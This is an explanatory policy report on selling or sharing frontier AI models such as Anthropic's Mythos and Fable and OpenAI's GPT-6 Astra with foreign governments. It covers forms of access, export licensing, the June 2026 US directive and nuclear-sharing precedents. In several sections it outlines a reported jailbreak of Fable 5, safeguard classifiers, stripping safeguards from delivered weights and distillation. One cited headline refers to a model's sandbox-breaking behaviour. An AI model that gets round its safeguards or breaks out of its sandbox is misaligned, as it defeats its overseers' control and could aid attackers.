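# Selling and Sharing Advanced AI with Foreign Governments

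## What a foreign government receives when it buys or is given advanced AI

A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable general AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. Some of these models can find unknown flaws in software, assist weapons research or do analysis for an intelligence service, and governments without such a company at home want to use them. A government may buy, borrow or be given this capability. It may receive a login, a copy of the model, a shipment of chips or the time of a team of engineers. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether such transfers should happen, who should approve and supervise them, and who should pay.

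### A European request

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, waited through much of 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 partners, none of them EU agencies, so that they could repair their own software first. This programme was named Project Glasswing. Germany's cybersecurity office had talked to the developers but had not been able to test the model, according to a news agency report of 11 April, *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026).

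OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, saw an opportunity and offered the European Commission a new model. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led OpenAI's side of the talks, made the offer in a letter, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic made its own offer to ENISA at the end of May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then had to agree on terms and on arrangements for "secure access" on the European side, according to a source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. During this process, a US government directive cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models for 18 days.

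By September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a successor to the Preview, for defensive use only. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that the agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. It received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA had. This matters because two agencies with "access" to the same model can have very different things.

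### Why one ability serves defence and attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in code that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. To find one, a model reads the code, guesses where an unusual input might cause trouble, and runs the program to check. A defender then reports the flaw to the software's maintainer, who fixes it, while an attacker writes an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to break in. Defenders often write exploits too, because exploiting a flaw is the surest way to prove that it matters. Anthropic found in its own testing that Mythos Preview, when a user told it to, identified and then exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities (zero-days) in all the major operating systems and browsers. The oldest flaw it found had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

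Dual-use means having both civilian and military or intelligence uses. A machine tool can cut parts for cars or missiles, but its owner has to choose which to make. The uses of a bug-finding model are harder to separate, because its defensive output is also useful to an attacker. The US government issued its June directive because it believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the limits on one of Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor, already known and within reach of other public models, which may well be right. But a list of fixes also shows attackers the flaws in any system that hasn't installed them, and it is hard to see how a filter could refuse that request and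 leave the model useful to a defender.

Suppliers decide what access to give based on who is asking and whose systems would be affected. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets ordinary security teams confirm that a flaw is real, but reserves exploit development for organisations that test systems with their owners' authority. This scheme does not suit governments well. ENISA does not conduct offensive operations, so it gives up little by promising defensive use. A state would give up more if its cyber-defence office were part of its signals intelligence agency, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ.

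### The forms a transfer can take

| Form | What the recipient can do | What the supplier can still see | Can the supplier undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Send requests and use the answers, within the supplier's limits | Requests and answers, for as long as it keeps them | Yes, within hours, except for what the recipient has already learned |
| Model in a data centre on the buyer's soil | The same, with its data at home; more if it runs the machines itself | Anything from full logs to nothing, depending on who operates the site | Partly: it can end service and updates, but the buyer's state controls the building |
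| Delivered weights | Run, copy and retrain the model, and remove its model safeguards | Nothing, unless the recipient reports | No |
| Chips and computing capacity | Train or run any model it can obtain | Little after a sale of chips; the amount of use if it rents out capacity | Sold chips, no, though they age; rented capacity, yes |
| Engineers' help and custom training | Fit a model to its own data and tasks, and learn to do so alone | What the engineers see while they are there | The help can stop, but the know-how stays |
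| Early access for safety testing | Probe a model before release, sometimes with its limits off | Depends on whose machines run the tests | Access can end, but the findings stay |

A recipient with hosted access uses the model over a network, while the supplier keeps the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The supplier can therefore log how the model is used. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for prompts to and answers from Mythos-class models, because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. By default no employee can read this data, but a small group of reviewers may do so when an automated system flags a conversation. Each reading goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Some customers are exempt from retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they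 control.

A foreign ministry may find this hard to accept. Its questions show which of its systems it is worried about, and a company in another country, or that company's cloud host, holds them for a month. For the supplier's home government the same logs are an attraction. Sabin (2026), in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, reported that Anthropic had described several cases of governments using its Claude models to watch people. A supplier that had shipped the weights would have had no such cases to describe. (They are the cases it caught, of course. Nobody outside the company can say how many it missed.)

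The supplier also learns about the customer from its application. A government red team, which attacks its own side's systems to test them, must give Anthropic its name, its leader and its rough headcount. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Approved organisations get at most 75 users at this level. A higher tier, for work on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, allows 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application for that tier together with the US government, which would therefore know about any foreign agency that applied.

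Hosted access is also the easiest form to end. The June letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 in the afternoon, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling the two models for all its customers. Ending access does not recover anything the recipient has already taken away, such as a set of unpatched flaws or a working exploit. The recipient can also use the model's answers to train another model. Anthropic calls this illicit distillation when others do it to Claude, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists it among the things the company tries to defend against.

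How much a data centre on the buyer's own soil changes depends on who runs it. If the company or its cloud partner runs the site, the buyer still has hosted access, plus the assurance that its data stays under its own law. If the buyer runs the site and disconnects it from outside networks, as an intelligence service would want for classified work, the supplier cannot monitor how the AI is used. The weights are then stored in a building that a foreign state can enter. Encryption and hardware locks can make them harder to extract, but the buyer's government can keep trying for as long as it wants.

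Delivering the weights outright removes even that obstacle. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer and train it to stop refusing certain requests. Other safeguards may not be included with the weights at all. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos, which differ in their added safeguards. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* describes these as classifiers that intercept dangerous-looking requests and pass them to a weaker model. A government that ran the public version's weights without those classifiers would have something close to the restricted version. Releasing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, makes it available to every government at once. Mistral, the French supplier, has published many of its models this way. ENISA is testing Mistral's models for hacking ability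 too, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026).

Chips give a government computing capacity but no particular model. With enough of them, it can run open-weight models, or train its own if it has skilled staff. The seller cannot take the chips back after delivery, but it can refuse to supply spare parts or the next generation of chips. A government that rents computing time in someone else's data centre depends on the data centre's owner, much as a government using a hosted model depends on the host. A company may also supply engineers to connect a model to a ministry's records or train a version on the ministry's own documents. If that version stays on the company's servers, the company can withdraw it, but the ministry's staff keep what they learned from watching the engineers.

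Early access for testing can give a foreign government more capability than any other arrangement, even though the recipient is only supposed to report on the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines leading models, often before launch. On 1 December it published results for GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build and has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in after just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. No human team was defending the network, and Peter Haigh of the National Cyber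 Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The models also ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the testers had a stronger tool than ordinary customers get.

Nobody is obliged to keep offering this access. An insider told Techzine that AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1, but Help Net Security reported that AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before the November release. The recipient also needs somewhere to do the testing, and the Commission planned to have a secure platform ready for this by the end of 2026.

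### The parties, and the licence between them

The company makes the model and sets its terms of use. Its home government can permit or forbid the transfer. The recipient agency uses the model and answers to its own government. A cloud host often owns the machines that run the model. Anthropic says that when customers use Mythos-class models through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's platform, the retained prompts stay in that host's cloud. Investors supply the money and stand to gain from more sales. One firm can hold several of these roles. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models, owns a large stake in the company and competes with it. According to TechSpot, Amazon was also the first to report the jailbreak to the US Commerce Department.

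An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item, or release controlled technology, to a foreign destination or person. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for dual-use exports. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. For example, if a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its own office, and she is not a permanent resident of the United States, US law treats this as an export to India.

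That rule matters more for AI than for most goods because AI companies employ many foreigners and serve customers whose nationality they have not verified. The June directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. There is a separate legal dispute about whether using a model over a network counts as an export at all.

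### The models by name

- Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) went only to Glasswing partners. About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries joined the first 50, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* sets out, each having to meet security requirements first.
- Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (9 June 2026) are one model with different limits. Fable 5 was for the general public, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported. It hands cybersecurity and biology questions to an older model, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). When the US restrictions ended on 30 June, Fable 5 returned widely and Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations.
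- Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has a public twin, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) confines Mythos 5.1 to the company's trusted access programmes. The 5.2 pair followed in November.
- GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) is OpenAI's.

Journalists often write just "Mythos", and some don't distinguish the Preview from the June models. For example, IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* describes Fable 5 as powering Project Glasswing, which began two months before Fable 5 came out. The difference mattered in June, when two early testers, Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the Preview while the newer models were unavailable to everyone (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

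A government learns more about what it is receiving from a model's configuration than from its name, even when the name is correct. In Anthropic's own test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. Opus 5.5, which is outside the restricted Mythos line, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled, Help Net Security reports. The test may overstate both models' abilities because the vulnerabilities were already public, but the gap between the models is small.

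### Five answers to the request

Some people would keep the most capable models at home because they think no promise from a foreign state is worth the risk of an attack with the same models. Others want officials to license transfers country by country and attach conditions to each, as they do for other dual-use exports. A third group would supply allied governments as a matter of policy, because an ally's weak networks endanger its partners. A fourth would let the companies choose their government customers, since the companies know the models best and can cut off a customer who misuses them. The most ambitious proposal is to put the capability under international control or shared ownership, so that no single country decides who may have it.

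## The case for keeping the most capable models at home

People who would refuse to share the most capable AI models with foreign governments argue that a few models give whoever holds them a large military or intelligence advantage. Friendly governments leak secrets, and some will be replaced by less friendly ones. A mistaken refusal is easier to reverse than a mistaken agreement, because a supplier often cannot take back what it has handed over. On this view, refusal should be the default, and anyone who wants an exception should have to argue for it.

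### The argument for refusal

An intelligence service that alone knows of a software flaw can use it to read a rival's mail until somebody patches it. A model that finds thousands of such flaws gives its owner a stock of them and time to repair its own systems before anyone attacks. Sharing the model reduces both benefits. Even an honest ally will report and patch flaws that the owner's spies were using.

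In June 2026 US officials talked mainly about repairing the government's own systems. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official wanted Anthropic's model locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that an official also said any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration for the same reason. This is an argument for a head start that lasts until the government finishes its repairs, though it would apply again to the next model that is much better at finding security flaws.

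Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI well beyond human ability would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". He wanted American companies to guard their weights and research as closely as weapons secrets, because China could otherwise steal technology that the United States declined to sell. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made non-proliferation one of three parts of their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), alongside deterrence and competitiveness. They compared advanced chips to the uranium and plutonium needed for nuclear bombs. They argued that governments should know where the chips are and that companies should keep weights secret and build safeguards into their models.

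Neither work recommends turning allies away. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about terrorists and other rogue actors, and they expect rival great powers to have advanced AI and to deter one another. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to work with a coalition of democracies. Refusing Britain or Japan therefore requires a further reason, and the usual one is that models shared with allies can leak.

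The restricted models themselves provide some evidence for this. In April, outsiders used information from a data breach to gain unauthorised access to Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. In early June, the White House asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic did so at once. US officials had by then reviewed a list of 111 organisations with early access and considered export controls because of those linked to China, according to *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026), which cites the Washington Post.

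The public case against SK Telecom is weak. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that SK Telecom earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. The company denies having any ties to the country. Its parent, SK Group, has large Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy, but SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, received Mythos in the same round. The officials may have known something they did not publish. The public facts are evidence that Washington distrusted a company in an allied country, but much weaker evidence that the company leaked anything.

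Changes of government are a slower danger. The United States sold F-14 fighters to the Shah of Iran in the 1970s, and after the 1979 revolution they belonged to the Islamic Republic. Washington could at least stop supplying spare parts for the jets, whereas a government that holds a model's weights needs only computers to keep using it.

That comparison fits delivered weights much better than hosted access. The more a hosted customer uses a model, the more it keeps after a cut-off, though a supplier that watches the logs can limit this. The claim that a transfer is irreversible therefore supports a firm ban on shipping weights, but only a weaker rule for everything else.

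The case for refusing by default rests on comparing the harm from mistaken transfers with the harm from mistaken refusals. A transfer is worth making when its benefit exceeds the chance that the capability reaches an adversary multiplied by the loss if it does. Supporters of refusal think that loss would be enormous and that nobody knows how likely it is. If the government waits, it gives up only the benefit that would have come during the wait, and it may learn more about how likely the loss is. This reasoning is sound as long as waiting does no permanent harm. But an attacker could get into an ally's power grid in July through a flaw the model would have found in June, and granting access in August wouldn't undo that. The comparison should therefore include the irreversible harm that refusal can cause.

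### The atomic precedent

The United States has withheld information about a powerful technology from its closest ally before. Britain had an early lead in atomic research. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235. A government committee code-named MAUD reported in 1941 that such a weapon was feasible. British officials passed the findings to Washington, then responded coolly when the Americans suggested a joint project. By the end of 1942 the American effort was far larger than the British one, and its managers had begun to restrict what they told Britain.

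Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt repaired the breach between their countries over atomic research with the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. They promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give a third party information about it without each other's consent. Churchill let Roosevelt decide what industrial and commercial benefit Britain should have after the war. Scientists working on the same problem in the two countries would exchange results fully, but sharing information about designing and running the large plants needed separate approval from a Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members.

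The consent clause had one serious use, on 4 July 1945, when Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson told the committee that Britain agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan.

Roosevelt and Churchill had also signed a note at Hyde Park in September 1944, agreeing that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat until both sides chose to end it. They did not tell Congress about either document, so Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had broken that February, and in March British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the Canadian side of the project.

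The Act created a class of secrets called restricted data, which covered the manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. It made no exception for Britain. Congress ruled out exchanging information with other countries, even on industrial uses, until it had declared by joint resolution that effective international controls existed. Courts could impose the death penalty for passing restricted data with intent to injure the United States. Harry Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946. McMahon reportedly said later that he would not have written it that way if he had seen the Quebec Agreement.

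A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb alone. A year later Britain gave up its say over American use of the weapon, along with a large share of the uranium ore from the Congo, in return for exchanges on a short list of technical subjects. The two governments were discussing a fuller exchange in January 1950 when Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs had worked at Los Alamos as part of the British mission and had given the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb. The talks collapsed after his confession. In 1951 the diplomat Donald Maclean, who had been a Soviet agent while serving as a British secretary of the Combined Policy Committee, fled to Moscow.

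Britain tested its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952, off the Monte Bello Islands in Western Australia. Congress loosened the Act a little in 1954, mainly so that allies could plan around American weapons. The larger change came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, which made American secrecy look less useful, and Britain exploded a hydrogen bomb of more than a megaton on 8 November. Dwight Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan had met in Washington between those dates and agreed to seek a change in the law.

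Eisenhower signed the amendment on 2 July 1958, and the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. They could now exchange weapon designs, and Britain could buy a submarine reactor and its fuel. Each side promised to get the other's authorization before passing on what it received. Congress allowed such exchanges only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own atomic weapons, and at the time only Britain had. The agreement is still in force, and a 2024 amendment removed the expiry date from its main provisions.

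Supporters of refusal can draw on this history. Fuchs reached Los Alamos because an ally vouched for him, and Maclean sat in on the meetings that were supposed to control the sharing. After the McMahon Act, Britain took six years to test a weapon its own scientists had helped to design. When Washington resumed the exchange, Britain already had a hydrogen bomb, so the agreement created no new nuclear power.

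Their opponents can point out that the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years before Britain, the ally the Act had shut out. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, both Americans, also passed secrets from Los Alamos to Moscow, so excluding foreigners would not have stopped the leaks. Britain spent scarce money repeating work it had helped to do the first time. The 1958 terms then rewarded Britain for building the bomb Washington had refused to share, and any ally that wants AI today could conclude that it should build its own.

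The spying seems to me better evidence about staff than about customers.

Klaus Fuchs knew how the atomic bomb worked because he had helped design it. His nearest equivalent today is an engineer with access to a model's weights. A foreign official who can only log in and use the model learns far less about how it works.

### The directive of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release and expressly avoided a licensing system. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. On 10 June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and named Mythos as the "emblematic example" of the danger (Hendrix, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

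On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

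Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent his letter that afternoon. He wrote that Anthropic would need a licence before it provided either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited export-control provisions on technology that an adversary's military intelligence might use, but did not explain why he was imposing the requirement. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out, Americans included, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

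Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick exempted more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that his department had first weighed the "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach someone other than the approved user. John Coleman, a lawyer at a free-speech organisation, complained in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) that "no one knows how these companies are picked".

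Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Although the release was under a voluntary system, Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

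### What the government and Anthropic each say happened

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the fullest version of the government's account on 13 June. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had reported the bypass, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it had reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused. Sacks thought a bypass that gave access to a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition, and he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He denied any link with the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

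Other officials were angrier. One said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough. Another said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork." Senior White House officials described the controls as a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

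Anthropic denies that it refused to fix anything. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained only a demand to withdraw Fable 5, with no details, and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. When it launched the model, the company had warned that no developer could yet prevent every bypass. It had tried to make bypasses narrow or expensive, and to watch for misuse. Anthropic also said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the weaknesses it had seen led to no harmful result.

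The accounts differ in tone, but in both, the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and Anthropic left it up. An official could call that refusing to fix the problem, while the company could call it waiting to hear what the problem was. The accounts disagree on whether the government had cleared the launch. Anthropic claims the government explicitly approved it, but a source close to the company told Axios only that officials knew of the plan and did not object.

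Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Administration officials maintained that the bypass gave access to the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. They have not published evidence for this, and Anthropic's tests suggest otherwise, though the company was judging its own product.

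Supporters of refusal can also cite Anthropic's claim in the same post that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. About 100 security professionals disagreed in an open letter, calling such models "quite good" but "not uniquely good". If they are right, refusal protects a smaller advantage than either the government or the seller claims.

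The White House may have had another motive. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That suspicion would explain the scope of the order better than a flaw in the public model does. But Anthropic says officials never raised Chinese access when discussing the bypass and the controls.

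### Allies and foreign staff

Anthropic already barred users in China, so the order added little against the countries Washington fears most. Most of the new burden fell on others. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) points out that Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy lost access on the same terms as everyone else. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling". The same administration had been loosening controls on chips for China, and several allies were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. According to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Ball also said the order had made the official programme for exporting American AI irrelevant.

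Supporters of refusal can fairly argue that a blanket order gives officials time, because they cannot sort 190 countries by trustworthiness on the day they come to believe a dangerous capability is loose. Even allies have companies and contractors whose links nobody in Washington has checked. This could justify a blanket order for a few days, but it does not explain why Lutnick, who had two weeks to sort countries, exempted American institutions and no allied government. A French engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 from 26 June, but the French cyber-defence agency could not.

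The SK Telecom case did not require a worldwide ban, because officials had named one customer they distrusted and Anthropic had removed it without any threat of export controls. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person regardless of country or use.

There was some reason for the order to cover foreign staff. People inside the company can learn how a model works and may be able to reach its weights, and Fuchs spied from inside the wartime project. But that project also depended on foreigners. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942. Many of Anthropic's foreign-born employees needed the two models for their work, and the order cut off their access during the two weeks when the government wanted the company to repair one of the models. Screening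 people by role and access would have addressed the insider risk more directly than excluding them by nationality.

Allied customers waited longer than the staff. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when its international partners could have Mythos 5, although no licence was required. The company changed its privacy policy during the dispute so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq. If it uses that information to screen users, it could apply another order like June's only to foreigners, and American customers would have much less reason to object.

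## The case for licensing transfers country by country

Howard Lutnick's June directive imposed the same licence requirement on every foreign country. People who favour licensing country by country would have officials distinguish between applicants. A government that wanted an advanced model would first accept published conditions. Officials would approve each transfer under those conditions, and the supplying country's legislature could object. Close allies might get easy terms and distrusted states none, but each government would know the requirements in advance.

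A supplier has the most influence before it delivers. A foreign agency that badly wants a model may agree to logging or a ban on retraining, which it would have little reason to accept once it has the model. Publishing the conditions lets an applicant compare its terms with its neighbour's, which makes it harder to favour one country in secret. The legislature can stop a president from trading a dangerous capability for something unrelated, such as an arms order.

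The United States has sold civil nuclear technology in roughly this way since the 1950s. The conditions have failed when buyers interpreted them to suit themselves and when American presidents relaxed them for customers they wanted to please.

### Atoms for Peace

By late 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had nuclear weapons, and the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international ownership of dangerous nuclear work, had failed. On 8 December Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan to the United Nations in his Atoms for Peace speech. Governments would give some of their uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency, which would use it in medicine, farming and electricity generation.

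The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but most nuclear trade went through agreements between two governments. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made these possible by letting American companies own reactors under licence and letting the government share material and information with any country that had signed an agreement under section 123. The partner promised not to use what it received for atomic weapons or any other military purpose, and not to pass it to unauthorised people. The agreement then had to go before a congressional committee for 30 days. Turkey signed the first one in June 1955, for a research reactor.

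### India's "peaceful" explosion

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS. India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes. The United States sold India about 20 tons of heavy water, which the reactor needed to sustain a chain reaction, under a contract with a similar promise. Neither agreement let the supplier inspect the reactor. India extracted plutonium from the spent fuel at a plant that an American engineering firm had helped to design, and on 18 May 1974 it used that plutonium in a nuclear explosion under the Rajasthan desert.

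Indian officials said they had kept their word because this was a peaceful nuclear explosion, the kind that might one day help with mining or earth-moving. The idea was more respectable then. The United States had been studying since 1957 how to use nuclear explosives to dig harbours and release natural gas. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which India refused to sign, offered the benefits of such explosions to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

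The United States had told India in 1970 that it would not regard a nuclear explosion as peaceful use. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, wrote the same to Indira Gandhi the next year. India did not accept this interpretation, and the suppliers could not add a definition to promises India had made 15 years earlier. Raja Ramanna, who had directed the work on the device, said in 1997 that it was a bomb and that the test was "not all that peaceful".

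Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and published common guidelines in 1978. They would sell only to governments that ruled out nuclear explosives, whatever their stated purpose. The seven countries' group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines are not legally binding.

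Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act the same year. The act put the ban on all nuclear explosives into section 123. It also required a buyer without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspection) on all its peaceful nuclear work, including anything it had built itself or bought elsewhere.

The new rules caused a fight over India almost at once. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses nuclear exports, refused to approve a shipment of American fuel to an Indian power station, and President Jimmy Carter overruled it. The House voted 298 to 98 to stop the shipment, but the Senate let it through by 48 to 46.

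India eventually got an exception. In 2006 Congress passed a law that allowed a nuclear agreement with India even though it kept its weapons and did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. In return, India opened more of its civilian reactors to inspection. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, points out that no American company has sold India a reactor since the agreement was completed in 2008.

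### What a nuclear customer must accept today

A country needs a 123 agreement before it can buy American reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026) explains. Section 123 now sets nine requirements, which the U.S. Code's *Title 42* lists in full. The customer must keep nuclear safeguards on everything it receives for as long as it holds it, even if the agreement ends. It may not use what it receives for explosives or military purposes, and it must physically protect the material. A state without nuclear weapons must also accept safeguards on the rest of its peaceful nuclear programme.

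Several terms give the United States a say in what happens after a transfer. The customer needs American consent before it passes anything on, enriches or reprocesses the material, or chooses where to store plutonium and highly enriched uranium. If it explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA nuclear safeguards, the United States may demand everything back. The same terms apply to anything the customer builds with transferred sensitive technology.

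The State Department negotiates the agreement, and the Energy Department must concur. The secretary of state writes an assessment, with a classified annex, of whether the controls are good enough. The president must find in writing that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk. Congress then has 90 days of continuous session: 30 for consultation with two committees and 60 for a review with public reports. The agreement takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it.

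That veto used to be stronger. Congress could once stop an agreement with a concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. The Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes in 1983, and Congress changed the procedure in 1985. Opponents now need two-thirds of each house if the president vetoes their resolution. But if a president exempts a country from one of the nine requirements, the agreement fails unless Congress votes for it. AI legislation could most usefully copy this last rule, because it requires a president who departs from the published terms to win a vote.

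Exports still need authorisation after a 123 agreement is signed. The NRC licenses equipment and material under 10 CFR Part 110, while the Energy Department regulates technology and assistance under 10 CFR Part 810. An engineer who sends reactor drawings to a foreign utility, or trains its staff, needs the Energy Department's authorisation. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025), the department treats a 123 agreement as a minimum requirement for its general authorisations, which cover routine sharing with a whole country. It can still authorise particular projects without one, and between 2017 and 2019 it approved seven applications to share know-how with Saudi Arabia, which had no agreement at the time.

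The United States has negotiated Section 123 nuclear cooperation agreements with 50 countries, Taiwan and the IAEA, according to the National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation*. Trump has ordered the State Department to pursue at least 20 more by January 2029.

### Two Gulf states

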